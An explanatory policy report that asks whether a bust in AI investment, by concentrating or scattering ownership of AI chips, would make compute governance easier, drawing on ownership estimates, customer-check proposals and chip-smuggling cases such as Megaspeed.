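# Whether consolidation of AI compute after an investment bust would make compute governance easier

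## Rules on AI chips and who owns the chips now

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development through rules on who may own, rent or use large amounts of compute. These rules apply to whoever holds the chips, and many current holders bought them with borrowed money during an investment boom. If the boom ends in a bust, many chips will change hands, and governments may find the new owners easier or harder to supervise than the old ones.

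### Why regulators look to the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating hardware. AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone with a copy can pass on without losing it, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time. From this difference, the paper derives four properties that make compute convenient to regulate.

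Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one cluster, a large building and a lot of electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes, as the research group Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever controls a machine can stop others from using it. It is far harder to stop people from using a model once copies are circulating.

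Compute is also quantifiable. Chips have rated speeds, so anyone with a list of chips can add up their power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Rated speed is only a rough guide to how fast a chip does real work. A similar calculation that includes running time gives the total number of operations in a training run. Legislators can therefore write a training-compute threshold into law, so that a rule applies to a model or developer above a set number of operations (FLOP).

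The last property is a concentrated supply chain. A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the circuits. A government with influence over those companies can influence where new chips go.

These properties apply to second-hand chips to different degrees. The supply chain allows control over a chip's first sale, but a chip resold by a bankrupt company has already left that chain. Large clusters are easier to detect than individual chips, and if a liquidator splits a cluster of 100,000 chips into lots of fifty, each lot can fit in an ordinary server room. Excludability depends on the owner being willing to refuse access. A chip's computing power is as easy to calculate as before, but someone still has to know where the chip is.

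Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale compute out of the rules. They say the risks and limits of compute governance include the centralisation of power, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and diversion, which means moving a chip to a buyer or country that the law forbids.

### Three instruments

A know-your-customer rule requires a compute provider to establish who its customers are before renting to them. Banks follow the same kind of rule when they ask for a passport before opening an account. If an unfamiliar firm asked to rent several thousand chips, a cloud company would have to find out who owned or controlled the firm before giving it access.

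Reporting rules require chip owners or AI developers to tell a government about large clusters or large training runs. A training-compute threshold determines which runs must be reported, much as an income threshold determines who must file a tax return in many countries. The weakness of both is that people near the threshold have a reason to arrange their affairs to stay under it.

Chip tracking means keeping a record of where advanced chips are and who holds them. The record can draw on a registry, inspections or signals from the chips themselves. Location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, can back up the record. A registry stays accurate only if buyers and sellers report transfers, and a bust would produce many transfers in a short time, some of them by companies with no staff left to report them.

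Versions of all these ideas have already been published. Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms including an international chip registry and compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers, though they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, the equivalent of some 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

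Some sources still cite Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the five companies held about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips, which it had included under both Oracle and "Other" owners. The error had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Subtracting a million from a total of about 21 million raises a two-thirds share to 70 per cent, so the correction probably accounts for most of the difference between the earlier and current figures. The share rises over time in both versions.

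The 71 per cent figure is also a year old. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold during 2026 make up more than half of all the AI compute now in existence, and Epoch AI's ownership share covers none of them.

Nvidia's sales suggest that the boom has been spreading the company's chips among more owners during 2026, and that 71 per cent may overstate the hyperscalers' share today. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), $60.1 billion of this came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion, or 44 per cent, from other buyers. The growth rates Tunguz quotes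 imply that other buyers' share was only about 31 per cent a year earlier. However, sales in dollars don't directly measure who owns compute, and these figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The other 29 per cent at the end of 2025 belonged to a mixed group. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world total through official channels. CoreWeave held about 852,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 4 per cent, by Epoch AI's estimate. It is the largest of the neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies that rent out AI chips they have often bought with borrowed money. SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000, a little under 3 per cent. Nobody has fully identified the owners of the remaining 17 per cent or so of the world's AI compute.

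Other neoclouds probably make up the largest part of that 17 per cent. There are at least dozens, and the better-known ones include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Most are small. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen in the United States and Europe combined. Neoclouds overlap heavily with "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's marketing term for computing capacity that governments outside the United States promote in their national interest. Such projects brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Despite the name, companies own most of them. Enterprises that buy chips for their own use come next, along with research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Tesla, one of these enterprises, disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

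Sales records do not show where all AI chips are, because some are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. By comparison, Chinese customers had openly bought 400,000 from Nvidia since 2022. Most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. Epoch AI assumes that none leaked from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so its figures are not evidence that large owners leak less, although the reported routes do run through smaller firms.

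Among Nvidia chips alone, the hyperscalers' share falls to about 60 per cent. The difference comes from Google's and Amazon's own chips, all of which Epoch AI attributes to the companies that designed them. Neoclouds mostly own Nvidia chips, so 60 per cent is the better starting point for the kind of chips that a wave of neocloud failures would put on the market.

"Ownership" is a loose term in all these figures. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that controls them, without strict legal criteria. Outside investors may own part of the equipment through a joint venture, and lenders may have a claim on it as collateral. Such arrangements are spreading. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the five hyperscalers' capital spending at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The projection for 2026 is more than $800 billion, which would be more than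 their operations bring in for the first time. Leases, joint ventures and private credit fill the gap, and they separate the companies that use compute from the investors who own the assets. After a default, a fund that has never run a data centre could have the legal right to sell the chips.

### Owning, operating and using

The owner of a chip has legal title to it. The operator runs the data centre, controls who can log in and sees the power bill. The user decides what the chip computes. One company can fill all three roles, as Google does when it trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, but the roles are often split between companies. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to rent all of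 Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. A registry of owners would list those chips under SpaceXAI even while Anthropic used them to train or run Claude.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, together with the companies that owned most of the chips.

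| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

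The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share of the world's working AI compute would be 38 per cent in the first case and about half in the second. Epoch AI thinks they probably used less than half.

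Much of the rest has little to do with frontier models. It runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, serves models from smaller developers, and supports work on images, biology and robotics. A rule covering every large cluster would therefore cover a lot of activity that nobody proposes to restrict. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so their share is rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a combined 20 per cent share and grow a third faster than the total each year double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Use could therefore become concentrated without a bust, even if the chips still had many owners.

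There may be other companies between a chip's owner and its user. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes start-ups that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it without owning any chips, though some have begun to buy them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that the location of a large AI system does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can reach many such systems remotely.

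Each instrument applies at a different point in this chain. Know-your-customer rules apply to companies that rent out compute, so they don't cover a firm that buys chips and runs them in its own building. When a cloud company's customer is a reseller, the company's checks identify the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Reporting duties fall on owners or developers, depending on how the law defines those duties. Chip tracking has to follow each successive holder, including a lender that seizes the hardware and an auctioneer that sells it. A change in who owns the chips could therefore strengthen one instrument without affecting another.

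Renting is also becoming less common among the largest users. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to have its own data centres, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that the company has also held early talks about leasing up to a gigawatt directly from a data-centre developer. An AI developer that runs its own machines has no cloud company to check its identity. This hardly matters for Anthropic, which regulators already know, but it would matter for an obscure buyer.

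### Two kinds of bust

In a credit-led bust, lenders stop funding AI companies while demand for compute stays strong. In a demand-led bust, customers buy much less compute, so rental and resale prices collapse. Either could bankrupt a neocloud with heavy debts. Companies with cash would compete for its chips after a credit-led bust, because the chips would still earn good money, but after a demand-led bust the chips might sell for a fraction of their original cost to almost anyone who could power them.

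Demand for AI chips looked strong in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent between the start of the year and May. Credit was weaker. Tunguz notes that by November Nvidia was tightening the terms on which it helped neoclouds finance their purchases. Demand could still fall later.

A bust of either kind would make compute governance easier if governments could enforce customer checks, reporting duties and chip tracking more easily on the chips' owners afterwards than on their owners today.

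## The case that a bust would make the rules easier to enforce

The optimistic argument is that a bust would leave governments with fewer companies to supervise. Neoclouds with heavy debts would be hurt most and would fail, and larger cloud companies would buy their chips or take over their customers. The survivors could spread the cost of compliance over more revenue, and most already employ lawyers and security staff. Their data centres would be too large to hide, and if one of them refused a customer, that customer would have few other places to get compute.

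Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) comes closest. Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, expects a bust to close some neoclouds and wants Congress to respond with know-your-customer rules for cloud computing and a new digital regulator. But Ramzanali treats concentration as part of the problem. Three companies already take 63 per cent of cloud revenue, and Ramzanali proposes splitting Amazon, Google and Microsoft so that no company owns both data centres and AI models. The claim that a few large providers are easier to supervise comes from writers on cloud regulation, who weren't writing about a bust.

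### What a cloud company can do for a regulator

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers play a role similar to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities for governments, and banks, which report suspicious payments. A provider can protect its customers' models from theft, record who used which chips, verify what customers tell it, and cut off those who break the rules.

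Record keeping is the easiest of these tasks because a provider needs most of the records for billing. After an accident or a crime, investigators could use them to trace a model back to its developer. Cutting off a customer is also simple, since the provider controls the machines. Security is harder. Heim and colleagues think ordinary precautions by a careful provider and customer would stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not hackers working for a state.

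Verification takes the most work. A provider can check a customer's identity and use its own billing records to calculate an upper limit on the operations in any training run, without reading the customer's code or data.

A provider can often tell what kind of work its chips are doing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside world. In one set of experiments, software that looked for such patterns told apart AI workloads built on ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves on a small range of hardware, so accuracy in a commercial data centre could be lower. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. Large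 providers should have an advantage because they see more workloads that they can use to build and test the software.

These powers explain why some researchers would rather regulate rented compute than chips that have been sold. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that normal billing already lets a provider monitor and limit each customer's use. A manufacturer has no such control over a chip it has sold. If a bust moved chips from companies that run them privately to companies that rent them out, providers could monitor more of the world's compute. The new owner might keep the chips for its own projects, but Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a technology company couldn't avoid them by saying it had no customer.

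### How the customer checks would run

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for checking customers. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting a training-compute threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million, and reviewing it regularly as training methods improved.

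Before a customer could exceed the threshold, the provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number and directors' names, and identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone to whom the customer planned to sublet it.

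Because some customers start small and keep adding chips, the provider would keep a running total of each customer's compute use, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or far more.

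The provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce. Warning signs would include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than leading models normally need. The unit could order the provider to suspend a customer, and the government could fine providers that ignored their duties.

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because the threshold would cover only a few customers of a few well-resourced providers, among which they named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. Customers usually negotiate purchases of this size with a sales team, so the provider already has a reason to check that the customer is real and can pay. By comparison, US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

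As of spring 2026, American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a letter in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring them to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) urged Congress to have the bureau finish the rule, without its section on reporting large training runs.

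The optimistic argument therefore holds only if governments pass the rules as well as enforce them. A bust might help get them passed, since Ramzanali expects Congress to look for reforms after a crash. But Ramzanali also warns that legislators in a hurry tend to shelve reforms that take time to draft.

### Why fewer and larger providers might help

Some of a regulator's work grows with the number of companies it oversees. A regulator with enough staff for ten thorough inspections a year, for example, could inspect each of five providers twice a year, but would need twenty years to inspect 200 providers once. Heim and colleagues think that providers themselves will need spot checks and perhaps licences, because they choose their own customers and could submit false reports.

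Consolidation would also make chips easier to track. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) combines customer checks with a global chip registry and a record of each chip's successive holders. Once the sales after a bust were over, a registry with fewer chip owners would need to collect reports from fewer companies.

Consolidation would also make it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among providers. A provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over several of its own data centres. If the customer uses several providers, each sees only part of the run, and they have to share information to see the whole. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. A merger of two providers would remove this problem for any run split between them.

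Heim and colleagues assume a threshold slightly above the compute used for current leading models, and a next generation that needs about ten times as much. By their rough estimate, a developer hiding a next-generation run would have to divide it among more than ten providers, all with enough spare chips. If a bust left fewer than ten such providers, the developer couldn't do it. But a run only 50 per cent above the threshold could be split between two providers, so consolidation would do much less to stop modest evasion.

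Larger companies can also spread the cost of compliance. Customer checks are becoming more demanding even without a new law, because cloud companies must already follow export controls. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that official guidance now includes warning signs specific to data centres and companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a certificate from the customer is unlikely to satisfy the authorities if other facts suggest diversion. The provider may need to examine the end users, the financing and any intermediaries.

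Much of that work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a compliance team cost $5 million a year, it would take 10 per cent of revenue at a provider with sales of $50 million, but 0.01 per cent at one with sales of $50 billion. Consolidation would save the most under a broad rule such as the bureau's 2024 proposal, which would apply to every foreign customer's account. It would save less under the Egan and Heim scheme, which already exempts providers too small to support a frontier training run.

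A large provider may not need to build a compliance team from nothing. Some providers hold classified government data, and many already have procedures for reporting child sexual abuse material and complying with European privacy law. A neocloud that has grown quickly may have to hire people for the same work while struggling to pay its lenders.

The argument about large sites is weaker. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, told companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. If one company bought five separate clusters of 10,000 H100s, each would still be below the reporting level. The sites would become easier to detect only if the buyer moved the chips into a larger building. A reporting duty based on a company's total holdings would avoid the reporting gap.

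With fewer providers, a refusal would also be harder to get around. If the remaining large providers applied the same standards, a suspicious customer could be turned away by all of them within a week. However, both papers on cloud regulation warn that customers may move to countries with weaker rules. A bust that closed American neoclouds but not foreign ones could encourage this.

### Five providers or two hundred

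A simple calculation shows how the number of providers could affect evasion. If each provider independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying with the rules, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of providers. The last column of the table assumes that every provider has the same amount of compute.

| Providers | Chance that all comply | Average number that fail | Share of compute at each provider |
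|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 10 | 0.5% |

With five providers, there is a good chance that a refused customer will find no lax provider. With 200, there is almost certainly at least one, and on average there are ten. This is the best numerical argument for consolidation, and it applies when a customer can shop around and needs only one seller.

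But the average share of compute at lax providers is 5 per cent in every row. Consolidation makes failures rarer but larger. One failure among five equal providers exposes a fifth of all compute, whereas one among 200 exposes half a per cent. Half a per cent would still have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for a large training run. But real providers differ greatly in size, and most small ones have much less than that.

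Failures are also unlikely to be independent. Providers may use the same identity-checking software, misread the same unclear rule, or notice that nobody has ever paid a fine. In the extreme case, a single cause determines whether they all comply or all fail. The chance that all comply is then 95 per cent whether there are five providers or 200, so consolidation would not raise it.

Banking offers an example of a shared failure. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, and the number of banks had little to do with the improvement.

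The share of compute at compliant providers measures coverage better than the number of compliant companies does. Suppose large providers hold 71 per cent of compute, the hyperscalers' share at the end of 2025, and meet the rules for 95 per cent of it. Suppose also that small providers hold the rest and meet the rules for 70 per cent of it. Total coverage is then about 88 per cent. If a bust moves 10 percentage points of the world's compute from small providers to large ones, coverage rises to about 90 per cent.

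The gain in compliance is the share of compute that moves from small providers to large ones, multiplied by the difference between their compliance rates. If 10 per cent of compute moves, and the rates are 95 per cent for large providers and 70 per cent for small ones, the gain is 2.5 percentage points. Both compliance rates are invented. If small providers comply as well as large ones, the gain is zero however many small providers go out of business.

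### Would a bust change enough?

One objection is that frontier compute is already concentrated in a few companies that regulators know well. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were far fewer providers able to support frontier AI than banks, and that few could supply enough compute for high-risk models. Their proposals were meant to work without a bust. If a government couldn't supervise a dozen such companies, it would probably struggle to supervise eight.

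Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that most evasion happens outside the dozen largest companies. A customer with something to hide has good reason to prefer an obscure provider that needs the money. The chip-smuggling routes that Epoch AI describes also run mostly through smaller firms. On this view, a bust could close many evasion routes even if it removed only a small share of the world's compute.

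That reply holds only if small providers check their customers less carefully than large ones do, and no study seems to have compared the two. The nearest evidence comes from Heim and colleagues. They interviewed six commercial providers of different sizes and read the privacy policies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda. Providers generally collect customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses, so small providers seem to have the basic information for an identity check. But customers can fake much of this information, and Heim and colleagues did not measure how often small or large providers investigate or refuse anyone.

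A small provider could plausibly comply either less well or better than a hyperscaler. It has less money for compliance and may be desperate to fill its data centre. But it may also have only three or four big tenants and know their managers personally, while a hyperscaler has far too many customers to know them all that way.

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon, the largest cloud company, although export controls barred it from buying them directly. Reuters journalists found the arrangement in Chinese procurement documents. Even a large provider can therefore fail to check its customers carefully, but one case isn't enough to tell which providers fail more often, because similar arrangements at small providers may never have appeared in a public document.

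Failures inside a large provider can also be hard for officials to see. The Carnegie Endowment's *Effects of Cloud Market Concentration* (2022) describes cloud companies' operations as complex, opaque and quick to change, and notes that several agencies often share responsibility for overseeing them. Providers may feel less pressure to deal with risks they think regulators can't monitor. A regulator watching five companies would have more time for each, but would also need staff who understood much more complicated businesses.

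Even if small providers are laxer on average, a bust might not remove the lax ones. Lenders close companies that can't pay their debts, and a careful neocloud with large loans is more likely to fail than a careless one that bought its chips with cash. CoreWeave is large, well known and heavily indebted. Its failure would move far more compute to new owners than the failure of a dozen obscure resellers, but a regulator could already find CoreWeave easily.

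## The case that cheap chips would scatter to unwatched buyers

If CoreWeave failed, its chips might not go to another large cloud company. In the pessimistic view, a bust would make chips cheap enough for small firms, brokers and foreign buyers unknown to regulators, and officials would lose track of hardware they can find today.

An early form of this view appeared in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) argued that a crash would weaken AI companies and give their critics a chance to win restrictions. Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that AI companies can cut their spending on training and research at short notice, but data centres that serve customers cost much more and need years of use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt cloud companies, Nesov argued, and the oversupply would make compute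 cheap. AI companies might neither gain nor lose overall.

Ellen accepted the point and found it worrying. Rental prices would fall towards the cost of electricity and operations, because the owners would already have paid for the chips. The remaining research teams would have cheap compute while the chips lasted, which she put at three years or more. Many of those researchers would have given up on scaling today's designs. With less pressure from investors to release products, they could try new designs, some of which might need much less compute and data.

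Ellen's worry concerns what researchers might invent, and it could come true even if no chips are sold. A know-your-customer rule would still cover a researcher who rents cheap compute from Amazon. Compute governance gets harder only if the chips also move to owners that governments don't monitor, or if desperate providers stop checking who their customers are. Another commenter, Knight Lee, expected larger companies to buy the failed ones, so that OpenAI, for example, might become part of Microsoft. But Lee was thinking of buyers who want an AI team, and a neocloud has little to offer them except its chips, power supply and contracts.

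### From falling prices to lost records

Low prices would bring in new buyers. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* gives a black-market price in China of about $489,000 for a rack of Nvidia B200 chips, which is the size of a large suitcase. That was roughly 50 per cent above the normal price, so the normal price was about $326,000. If a demand-led bust cut the price of a used rack by 80 per cent, it would cost about $65,000. A small company that could not have borrowed $326,000 might be able to pay $65,000 from its annual budget.

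Electricity and cooling would cost as much as before, which would limit how widely the chips could scatter. Nvidia's largest systems put 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack that draws over 100 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary office can supply. Older servers with eight chips are much easier to house.

Sellers would also have less reason to look closely at buyers. Suppose a liquidator holds $50 million of chips that lose 3 per cent of their value each month. Three weeks spent checking a buyer would cost about $1 million in lost value, on top of rent and security. A company that is closing down has no future business to protect, unlike a manufacturer, which expects to sell to the same customers for years and could lose its export licences.

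Large orders attract attention in today's market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts how a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so big that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation in person. If the broker bought second-hand servers from a bankrupt company, Nvidia would not be a party to the sale and would have no such opportunity.

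Brokers would then break up the lots. A broker matches a seller with a buyer and may never handle the hardware, so the broker's records may be the only link between the two. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told Tavenner (2026), in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that new chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way to the user, and that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. A resale after a bust would add more transactions.

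Small gaps in reporting add up as chips are resold. Suppose a liquidator splits a cluster of 100,000 chips into 2,000 lots of fifty, and each lot is sold twice more. If owners report 95 per cent of those sales to a registry, it will have a record of both sales for about 90 per cent of the lots, leaving roughly 195 lots, or 9,750 chips, untracked. A third sale would raise the loss to more than 14,000 chips. This assumes that sellers fail to report at random, but someone who plans to break the law will avoid reporting, so the missing chips would include a disproportionate number of the ones that matter most.

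### How many chips already escape control

The best evidence that chips can reach unwatched buyers comes from smuggling into China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first counts chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch AI compiled allegations from indictments and journalism, discounted them for error, and scaled them up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or some 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI then added an allowance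 for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Approach | Central estimate (H100-equivalents, to the end of 2025) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Weighted combination | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggled chips, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they had found 10 per cent, there would be nine undetected chips for each detected one, while at 80 per cent there would be one undetected chip for every four detected.

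Tavenner cites, without naming the source, an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security and Epoch AI borrowed assumptions about sellers from the same work.

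Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it may also have innocent causes, since two countries can record the same shipment differently when it travels through a third.

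The allegations are evidence that chips are diverted, but much weaker evidence that this happens through second-hand sales to small buyers. Two alleged schemes, one involving servers from the manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving the neocloud Megaspeed, make up about 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Both schemes involved new hardware and very large orders. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the company of sending $2.5 billion of servers towards China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026).

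Small sales do happen at the Chinese end. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors, many with a few dozen chips each, and a New York Times investigation that found nearly 100 shops. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Traders and data-centre suppliers find each other through social media groups, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which carries the Financial Times's reporting. One distributor quoted in that article said there was no shortage, comparing the trade to a seafood market.

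C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found even smaller purchases in Chinese government records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips came through companies without the usual credentials and were bundled into contracts worth millions. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so the true number is almost certainly higher. But 56 chips are too few to matter for frontier training, and a rule that missed every purchase of this kind could still cover nearly all large-scale AI work.

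### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to find chips even when their owner is large and several authorities are looking. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

From its founding to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI, which quotes these figures from Bloomberg, treats the difference of 50,000 as possible diversion. Its model also includes the possibility that none of the chips went to China, because some could have been in storage or on their way to a site.

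The US Department of Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. American agents and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed Huang. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms a criminal investigation but announces no charges.

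Singapore's police had started their own investigation in February 2025. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains why it was difficult. The companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. Declarations made in Singapore couldn't show that, so the police needed records from the countries at both ends of the route. The ministry says that Supermicro, which had supplied servers relevant to the case, gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to American authorities brought little help.

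In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information, and Singapore barred Huang from returning. The investigation of the company and six other people continues, though none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so the company now needs a licence to buy advanced American chips (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). In the listing, the government cited a significant risk of diversion but did not state that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and, according to Evertiq's *US confirms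 criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips.

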